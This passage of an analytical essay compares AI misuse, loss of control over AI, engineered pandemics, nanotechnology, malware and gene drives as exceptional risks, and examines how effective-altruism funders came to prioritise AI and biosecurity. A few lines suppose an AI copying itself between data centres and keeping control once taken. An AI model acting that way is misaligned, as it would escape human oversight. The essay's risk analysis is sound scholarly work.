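| Loss of control over AI | Partly: a capable system might copy itself, but would need scarce hardware | No: few companies can build the leading models | Unclear: one company may be paying for both sides | Yes: a system that had taken control would have reason to keep it |
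| Nuclear weapons | No: each bomb explodes once | No: the materials are very hard to make | Yes: no defence reliably stops a large missile attack | Partly: survivors could probably rebuild |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Partly: free-living replicators would spread, but factories would not | Yes: factories could make more factories from common materials | Unclear: the weapons and the defences are both hypothetical | Unclear: people could shut a factory but might not be able to remove replicators |
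| Self-spreading malware | Yes: it moves between computers unaided | Yes: a programmer with a laptop can write it | Partly: repairs are cheap, but many owners install them late | No: owners can usually wipe their machines and restore the files |
| Gene drives | Yes, but only as fast as the species breeds | Partly: the work needs a laboratory and trained staff | No: a second drive can overwrite the first | Partly: the second drive stays in the population |
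| Solar geoengineering | No: the particles fall out of the air within a year or two | No: a programme would cost billions of dollars a year | Partly: one state could act against the wishes of others | No: the cooling fades, though a sudden stop would bring rapid warming |

These ratings are rough, and a reader could reasonably change several of them. But no feature gets a clear yes for both pathogens and either AI risk. Pathogens score highest on self-replication and offence dominance, AI misuse on access, and loss of control on irreversibility.

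Counting points doesn't produce the usual pairing either. With two points for a yes, one for "partly" or "unclear" and none for a no, pathogens get 6, malware and nanotechnology get 5 each, and gene drives, AI misuse and loss of control of AI get 4 each. AI reaches 6 only if it gets the higher of its two scores on every feature, which combines the cheap access of misuse with the irreversibility of a takeover. That total doesn't describe any single way AI could cause a catastrophe, though combining the scores makes some sense for a government deciding whether to restrain AI, since it has to consider both risks. A single scenario could have both features if systems capable of escaping control became cheap to build.

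### Malware, gene drives and other hard cases

Nuclear weapons are enormously destructive, but they don't copy themselves and aren't cheap. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that the plants that refine their materials are unsuitable for other purposes, so governments can control them without watching everyone.

Malware fits the four features better than AI does, yet hardly anyone calls for an end to the programming skills behind it, because the harm has been too small. In 2017, the malware NotPetya spread around the world within hours. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, roughly 0.01% of the world's output that year and far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries more about biology than about cyberattacks because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have at least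 some hope of keeping up. The record is only partly reassuring, because past worms had human authors, and hospitals and power grids now depend more on computers.

Gene drives spread through living things, as a pandemic does, but only from parents to offspring. If a drive works perfectly, does its carriers no harm and meets random mating, an animal lacks it only when both parents lacked it. If a share *u* of the population starts without the drive, the share without it after *n* generations is

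*u* raised to the power 2ⁿ.

If 1% of a population carried a gene drive at the start, 92% would carry it after eight generations. This would take eight months in an insect that breeds every month, but about 200 years in humans, even starting with 80 million carriers.

Defenders would also have good ways to detect and counter a gene drive. *The offense defense balance of gene drives* explains that most gene drives rely on Cas9, a protein that occurs naturally only in bacteria, so finding it in an animal's cells is a sign of tampering. Scientists could then release a second drive that cuts out the first and spreads in the same way. A drive might still damage an ecosystem before anyone responded, and the second drive would itself permanently change a wild species.

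Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who invented the modern gene drive, at first feared that people would misuse it. According to an account published with *The offense defense balance of gene drives*, he shared the idea only after concluding that it favoured defence. He has reached the opposite conclusion about pandemic viruses, and warned in his interview with 80,000 Hours that engineering them is getting easier for untrained people. He has therefore applied the test of offence and defence to two self-spreading technologies and singled out only pandemic viruses as an exceptional risk.

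Solar geoengineering would affect everyone on Earth, but trial and error would mostly work. A government could begin by releasing a small quantity of particles, measure the effect, and let them fall out of the air if the results were bad. The main danger is that a war or an economic collapse might suddenly stop a large programme that had been masking a lot of warming for years.

### How nanotechnology lost its place

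Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, applied all four features to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), before AI and engineered pandemics were paired as they are now. He thought self-replication made these technologies different from earlier weapons, because one robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought individuals could use them without large facilities or rare materials. He saw defensive shields as either unachievable or as dangerous as what they guarded against, and he thought ideas could not be withdrawn once they were out.

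Joy insisted that he was not a Luddite and credited the Industrial Revolution with improving everyone's life. But he wanted people to give up research into the most dangerous technologies. His model was America's decision to abandon biological weapons because others could easily copy them once somebody had done the hard work of developing them.

Joy's concern about genetics was much like today's concern about engineered pandemics, but his concern about robotics differs from today's concern about AI. He imagined intelligent robots that could build evolved copies of themselves. He called replication inside computer networks a nuisance that could, at worst, disable a machine or take down a network. An AI that copied itself between data centres would be replicating in this way, but Joy did not consider what a program could do if it were more capable than the people trying to remove it.

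For several years, nanotechnology was a stronger candidate than pathogens to be grouped with AI. The abstract of *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) names nanotech systems and machine intelligence as examples of technologies that could transform the world, and does not mention biology. Respondents to the Oxford conference survey, who rated nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to cause extinction, were also asked about smaller disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports these median answers, among others.

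| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Respondents thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. For AI, the median estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, which suggests that respondents expected an AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone. The figures for nanotechnology may be too high, because Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers and warned that some respondents might have left a blank to mean zero.

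Joy had feared that a laboratory accident would release "grey goo", tiny machines that consume the living world to make more of themselves. By the time of the survey, respondents thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had made grey goo famous, had helped to shift concern away from accidents. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) described a paper he had written with Chris Phoenix, which argued that machines unable to replicate themselves would be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things. If so, a company would have no commercial reason to build anything like grey goo.

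The design Drexler came to favour was a "nanofactory", perhaps the size of a desktop, that would assemble products from common materials according to a data file. One nanofactory could make another. He calculated that it could double its productive equipment in less than three hours, which would turn one factory into about a thousand in little more than a day. Somebody would have to supply the materials and instructions, so nanofactories wouldn't have the kind of self-replication that makes pathogens dangerous. But the technology would be extremely cheap to acquire. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) therefore considered weapons a more pressing concern than grey goo, and gave drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium as examples.

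The same review found no scientific consensus that the technology could work. Britain's Royal Society had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. The US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but said in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would achieve. Drexler blamed slow progress on the lack of agreement about feasibility, while the physicist Richard Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. Open Philanthropy concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* adds that warning signs would very probably appear, such as companies forming to develop the technology, so people could wait before working on the problem.

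The main change, then, was in how feasible the technology seemed. Like Joy, Open Philanthropy asked whether the machines would replicate and whether small groups could use them. Joy's opinion had also depended on feasibility. He stopped worrying about nanotechnology in the early 1990s after physicists told him it might never work, and started again in 1999 when a friend told him that electronic parts made from single molecules had become practical. He then expected the breakthrough to molecular assemblers within 20 years, but it has not happened.

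In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid accepted that self-replication was a serious problem, but warned that technological forecasts like this one pay too little attention to the society around an invention. Joy's forecast failed, which supports their distrust of such forecasts, though the difficulty of the chemistry seems to explain the failure at least as well as anything society did.

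Leaving out nanotechnology because nobody can build it seems reasonable, but the same rule would leave out mirror bacteria, where many scientists already want restraint. There is stronger evidence that mirror bacteria are possible, because ordinary bacteria show that a cell of that general kind can live and reproduce, while no existing machine shows that grey goo could work. But the four features don't cover whether a technology is possible, so a list based on them would still include nanotechnology, with a note that it may never arrive.

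### Whether a technology needs all four

No candidate clearly has all four features. If "partly" and "unclear" also count, pathogens qualify and nanotechnology qualifies conditionally. Both AI risks still fail, because AI misuse lacks self-replication and loss of control lacks cheap access. AI therefore belongs on the list only if some of the features are optional.

The four features are better understood as separate contributions to a catastrophe, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Bostrom makes this point about his Type-1 vulnerability, where the more destructive a single incident is, the harder it can be to cause and still count as a vulnerability. Loss of control over AI is an extreme case, because the danger comes almost entirely from its severity and irreversibility. With pathogens, severity itself depends on self-replication, since a microbe that didn't spread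 between people would, like anthrax, harm only those exposed to it directly.

A simpler principle would make an exception of any technology whose first serious failure humanity might never recover from. This explains why malware, gene drives and geoengineering stay off the list despite their scores. But nuclear weapons could also qualify, depending on how likely a nuclear war is to end civilisation permanently. Like Alexander's rule against staking everything, the principle needs a minimum probability. The four features are reasons to think the probability is high or low, but they don't set that minimum.

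Restraint also depends on how much people would have to give up. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. These lasers have few of the four features and could never threaten humanity, but banning them meant giving up little. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when few people want a technology or when it needs large, visible facilities, and to fail when it is small, cheap and in demand. Few people want a pandemic pathogen, but someone could work on one in an ordinary laboratory. Companies and governments want frontier AI very much, but it needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide.

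## Is the pairing one community's priority?

If the four features aren't enough to single out AI and engineered pandemics, people may group the two for a less principled reason. A sceptic could attribute the pairing to effective altruism. On this account, a small circle of donors, institutes and writers settled on both risks about ten years ago, then funded the research, trained the researchers and quoted one another until their opinion came to look like a consensus.

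The ties are easy to find. Ord helped to found the movement. He, Bostrom and Sandberg all worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Snyder-Beattie worked there too before joining Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which had funded the institute. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, says it based its method for comparing problems on work by Open Philanthropy and another Oxford group, the Global Priorities Institute. Its pandemic profile cites Ord's argument that natural causes pose little risk of extinction and Snyder-Beattie's case for respirators, and directs job-seekers to Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. Coefficient Giving refers newcomers to 80,000 Hours in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The forecasting tournament that 80,000 Hours trusts most recruited its specialists from people already working on catastrophic risks.

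Some of the people who supply the figures depend on the same donor. Coefficient Giving recently renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving (2025) also lists Blueprint Biosecurity, whose researchers estimated the cost of the respirator stockpile, among the groups it has funded to make grants to others. Ten estimates from people who read one another's work and apply to the same foundation are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones, though a shared donor doesn't make a figure wrong.

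Nobody can check the community's motives directly, but people can check what would follow if it were simply justifying two causes it already favoured. It would probably have announced its criteria after choosing the causes. Outsiders would not have arrived at the same pair, and the list would have stayed the same whatever the evidence.

### How Open Philanthropy chose

Open Philanthropy began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Before Open Philanthropy had committed to any risk, Berger (2014) explained in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* that it would choose between risks by asking how important each one was, how crowded the field was with other donors, and how much a donor could achieve.

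Berger named three leading candidates, in order of preference: biosecurity, research on solar geoengineering and its governance, and AI. He thought each might have a 1% or greater chance of changing civilisation's course within 50 to 100 years, though he found the figure very hard to estimate. He left out nuclear weapons, which he did not consider less dangerous, because donors already spent tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security. American donors spent hundreds of millions on climate change, and he knew of no other global catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions from philanthropy.

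AI came last of the three, and only tentatively. Most academic AI researchers did not seem to regard the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, and Berger was inclined to defer to them. His colleague Holden Karnofsky disagreed in a note added to the post. He thought the stakes justified preparatory work even if it was unlikely to make a difference.

So the criteria did come before the choice, and applying them did not at first lead to the pair, which counts against the charge. But the criteria left a great deal to judgement, and the people judging were not neutral. Berger wrote that most of the people he could find who compared such risks broadly had connections to effective altruism, and that his own organisation had strong ties to it.

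He also did not use the four features, which include self-replication and cheap access, to select risks. He did observe that humanity may have to handle such threats correctly the first time, which is the main argument against trial and error. This makes a technology look exceptional to people who want restraint, but he counted it against working on these threats, because a donor would struggle to tell whether its grants were helping.

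By early 2015, Open Philanthropy (2015) had ranked biosecurity first, partly because it considered this field to address the most threatening risk on its list, with the possible exception of AI. Governments also spent heavily on biosecurity and foundations very little, so a small grant might influence a much larger public budget. In addition, the field was complicated enough to occupy a full-time specialist. AI shared the next tier with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms (disturbances from the sun that could damage power grids) and measures against several risks at once.

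AI then rose quickly among Open Philanthropy's priorities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, held a conference, and an open letter followed. Open Philanthropy took the letter as clear evidence that a wide variety of relevant experts thought AI carried real risks worth researching in advance. Elon Musk committed $10 million to such research. Later in 2015, after recommending a grant of about $1.2 million to support the institute's work, Open Philanthropy made AI a top priority alongside biosecurity.

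In March 2016, Open Philanthropy's web page *Global catastrophic risks* (2016) listed only two focus areas, biosecurity and advanced AI. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* (2016) confirmed that the organisation did not plan to prioritise any other global catastrophic risk.

Berger had complained of seeing no rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers. The letter supplied part of what he wanted, but it did not assess how likely a catastrophe was. A researcher could sign it because some precautions seemed sensible, without believing that AI belonged in the same class as a pandemic. The move from third place to the top also suited Karnofsky, who had favoured the cause before the conference.

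### What a high ranking measures

A donor can prioritize a cause without believing that it addresses an exceptional danger. Karnofsky set the same target of at least $10 million in grants for biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, although criminal justice reform does not address a threat to human survival.

The method that 80,000 Hours uses makes this explicit. It estimates the good that an extra dollar, or an extra person, would do by multiplying three quantities:

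(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar).

The three criteria for ranking problems are their scale, how solvable they are, and how neglected they are. Suppose two dangers are equally solvable, but one is ten times as great and people already spend 100 times as much on preventing it. An extra dollar then does ten times as much good against the smaller danger, which therefore ranks higher.

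Problems can differ greatly in how neglected they are. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* compares the roughly $300 billion the world spends on global health each year with the less than $100 million spent on factory farming, a factor of at least 3,000. On the framework's logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, that is a difference of about seven points, before accounting for how bad either problem is.

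80,000 Hours warns that defining a problem differently can make it look more or less pressing. Pandemics are an example. A 2024 estimate put global spending on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks at around $130 billion. But Gregory Lewis, who contributed to the pandemic profile, estimates that only about $1 billion a year goes towards reducing the most catastrophic biological risks, counting broader work to the extent that it helps. Narrowing the problem from "outbreaks" to "catastrophic outbreaks" therefore makes it look 130 times as neglected, a gain of about four points.

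The scale of the problem should shrink at the same time, because the narrower definition leaves out ordinary epidemics. How much it shrinks depends on the reader's values, so two people who agree on every fact about viruses could still rank engineered pandemics very differently. If someone cares mainly about people alive today, ordinary epidemics may account for much of the harm, but leaving them out hardly matters to someone who gives great weight to all the generations that extinction would prevent. 80,000 Hours says it cares most about threats that could end humanity or derail civilisation, because it prioritises effects on future generations.

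80,000 Hours guesses that catastrophic pandemics are "somewhat less pressing" than advanced AI, but probably not by a huge margin. It says the science behind biosecurity is well established and specialists know several concrete measures that would very likely help, whereas AI safety researchers follow competing approaches and agree on little. It still ranks AI higher because it thinks the existential risk is greater and the field more neglected. It adds that someone with a background in biology might do more good by working on pandemics even if AI is the greater danger. This advice is useful for choosing a career, but it can't settle which technologies deserve restraint.

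### One donor's weight

Coefficient Giving has rapidly increased its grants for work on both risks. Its figures for AI cover technical safety, security and efforts to build the field.

| Year | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | More than $150 million so far |

One person leads the donor's grantmaking on both AI and biosecurity, but in the two complete years AI received between five and six times as much funding.

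Coefficient Giving had made more than 140 biosecurity grants, worth over $260 million in total, by March 2026, according to a copy of its fund page on Longterm Wiki. That is about 1% of what the United States is spending on biodefence in 2026 alone, which is hardly enough for one foundation to have created a consensus across a whole profession. The money could have much more influence over the few specialists who work on the worst cases, who are the people journalists and forecasters ask about extinction.

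AI safety is more exposed to a single donor's influence. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI. A billion dollars would be $1 million for each of them, although the money also pays for computing power and for people outside that count. When one donor is so important to a field, its researchers are poorly placed to tell that donor it has chosen the wrong problem.

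### Lists drawn up by other people

In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and other prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2026) cites the statement as a sign of how widespread the concern is. The organiser, the Center for AI Safety, had received grants from Open Philanthropy. But the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had become leading AI researchers long before effective altruism existed, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

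These signatures are good evidence that fear of AI extends well beyond one movement, but much weaker evidence for pairing AI with engineered pandemics. Most of the signatories had no special knowledge of disease. They used pandemics and nuclear war as examples of dangers that governments already took seriously, and they did not mention engineered pandemics specifically.

Officials who compile national risk registers are further from the community, but their work has a different purpose. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register was meant to help people plan for emergencies over the next few years, so it can't confirm or refute a claim about extinction. It put the chance of a pandemic within five years at 5% to 25% and rated the impact "catastrophic", the highest band, as it did for a nationwide loss of electricity. It classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing challenge that develops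 more slowly than an emergency. The register does show that civil servants worry about pandemics for reasons unrelated to Ord's arguments.

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), prepared for the US Department of Homeland Security under a 2022 law, examined six dangers: AI, severe pandemics, nuclear war, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. It concluded that the overall risk was likely to rise over the next decade because of human activity, which affects the first four. Congress, not effective altruists, decided what the assessment had to cover. RAND itself is less independent of effective altruism. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given it more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

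The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the broadest official backing, since more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Its chair, Bengio, had signed the 2023 statement, so the report and the statement are not wholly separate. The report covers only AI, so it can't rank AI against other risks. It discusses biological weapons as something people might use AI to make, and loss of control as another danger. This supports the causal link between AI and pandemics, but not the claim that the two risks are alike.

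Other people worried about both technologies before effective altruism had a name. Joy discussed engineered organisms and intelligent robots in 2000, though he also included nanotechnology, and Rees published his warnings about biology in 2003.

Outsiders therefore do identify both risks, but seldom only these two. The 2023 signatories added nuclear war, and RAND added nuclear war and climate change. Open Philanthropy narrowed its own list partly by looking for risks that other donors weren't funding, so its two focus areas are not a ranking of the greatest dangers. Someone who generally welcomes new technology could still have a separate reason to leave nuclear weapons off a list of exceptions, since governments already restrict them and hardly any enthusiasts object.

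### Objections from biosecurity specialists

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, asked in the title of a 2019 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whether "splashy philanthropy" would cause her field to focus on the wrong risks. She worried that Open Philanthropy's money was drawing attention to catastrophes extremely unlikely in the near term.

Open Philanthropy could accept much of this and keep its priorities. Berger had written in 2014 that natural pandemics, especially influenza, were probably the greatest current threat, and that new biotechnology might lead to greater ones over the medium or long term. A donor who cares about the whole century, and about people not yet born, can reasonably spend money on a threat that probably won't materialize for decades. To that extent, the two sides disagree about time horizons and values rather than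 biology. But the further ahead a donor looks, the more the case for spending depends on forecasts that nobody has shown to be reliable.

Whether the money distorts the field depends partly on what it buys. 80,000 Hours replies that many measures against the worst pandemics also help with ordinary ones, since better masks work against any respiratory infection and better surveillance detects small outbreaks as well as large ones. That is true of the proposals it favours most, but the overlap can't be complete. When Open Philanthropy considered programmes that would serve both purposes, it worried that they might drift from their long-run mission, which would not be a risk if the same measures were always best for both.

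Specialists who spoke to Transformer objected instead to the link with AI. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said that most of the work needed to make biological disasters less likely doesn't involve AI at all. His organisation's name suggests that he takes catastrophic risks seriously. Steph Batalis agreed that money would help most if spent on basic gaps in biosecurity. Transformer notes that the US government had meanwhile been cutting public health, laying off nearly a quarter of the staff at the Department of Health and Human Services.

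Manheim and Batalis object that discussing engineered pandemics mainly as a consequence of AI leads people to the wrong remedies. Neither claims that such pandemics are a minor danger. Someone who pairs engineered pandemics with AI because the two risks are alike could agree, and spend the biosecurity budget on sewage sampling and checks on DNA orders.

Batalis also explained why the dispute is hard to settle. Security researchers can study a huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks, but there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, she said, it is hard to know whether a lack of knowledge has prevented more of them. The lack of cases weakens the alarming and reassuring views about equally.

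The most thorough scepticism comes from outside biology. In a long series of posts called *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that effective altruists greatly overestimate several existential risks, including engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours recommends the series to its readers, which a group trying to manufacture a consensus would be unlikely to do, but a link at the foot of a page is only weak evidence of openness. Ord has said that he left out much of what he found most dangerous in biology. As long as people who share his concern do the same, critics like Thorstad can judge only the public part of the case.

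### How the priorities have moved

In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, 80,000 Hours co-founder Todd recalls that the organisation initially focused on global health and came to recommend work on pandemics before Covid-19 and on AI before ChatGPT. Both recommendations look better now than they did at the time. But only the prediction that pandemics and AI would become important has had any confirmation, and that is easier to get right than the claim that either could end civilisation.

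80,000 Hours says on its current website that it has ranked advanced AI and catastrophic pandemics as top issues since 2016, but its ranking from that year put AI higher. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the top group consisted of AI, research on how to set priorities, and the promotion of effective altruism itself. Every other area that 80,000 Hours had assessed was only "sometimes recommended", so pandemics can't have been higher than the second group. A suspicious reader might also see self-interest in the community's decision to include its own growth among the top causes.

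80,000 Hours has since given AI even higher priority. In June 2025, it added more AI-related problems to its list because advances in the technology had brought new ones into view (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). It had also decided to concentrate on helping the transition to AI as capable as humans go well. By January 2026, the list ranked power-seeking AI first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third (reprinted in Small Wars Journal, 2026). The second entry is largely about what people might do with AI that obeys them. Two separate dangers from AI now rank above engineered pandemics, so the list no longer treats AI and pandemics as much of a pair.

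One of the movement's smaller funds has gone further. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announced in 2026 the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Its successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, does not, for now, support work on biosecurity or nuclear weapons except where they overlap with AI.

At least for AI, these changes followed evidence, because the systems improved faster than even 80,000 Hours had expected. The changes are harder to explain if the community were merely defending a fixed pair. But by the community's own method, a cause should lose rank as its funding grows. If all spending on AI safety had grown as fast as Coefficient Giving's, about sixfold in two years, AI would have lost around a point and a half for neglectedness on the 80,000 Hours scale. Keeping AI at the top requires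 judging that the danger, or the chance of reducing it, has grown by at least as much. Coefficient Giving makes roughly that judgement when it argues that transformative AI may arrive within a few years.

Nuclear war is a harder case for the community. Open Philanthropy left it out in 2014 because other donors were already funding work on it. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, the largest of those donors, announced that it would leave the field. By the 2014 criteria, this should have made nuclear war a higher priority. But in 2026, AI and biosecurity were still the only catastrophic risks with their own funds at Coefficient Giving. It has another fund for catastrophic risks outside those two areas, and a copy of the fund's page on Longterm Wiki gives a total of more than $400 million, more than the biosecurity fund had spent, though it is unclear from that total how much went to nuclear security.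 Coefficient Giving may have concluded that grants could do little to prevent a nuclear war. That would be a legitimate reason under its criteria, but it differs from the one Berger gave.
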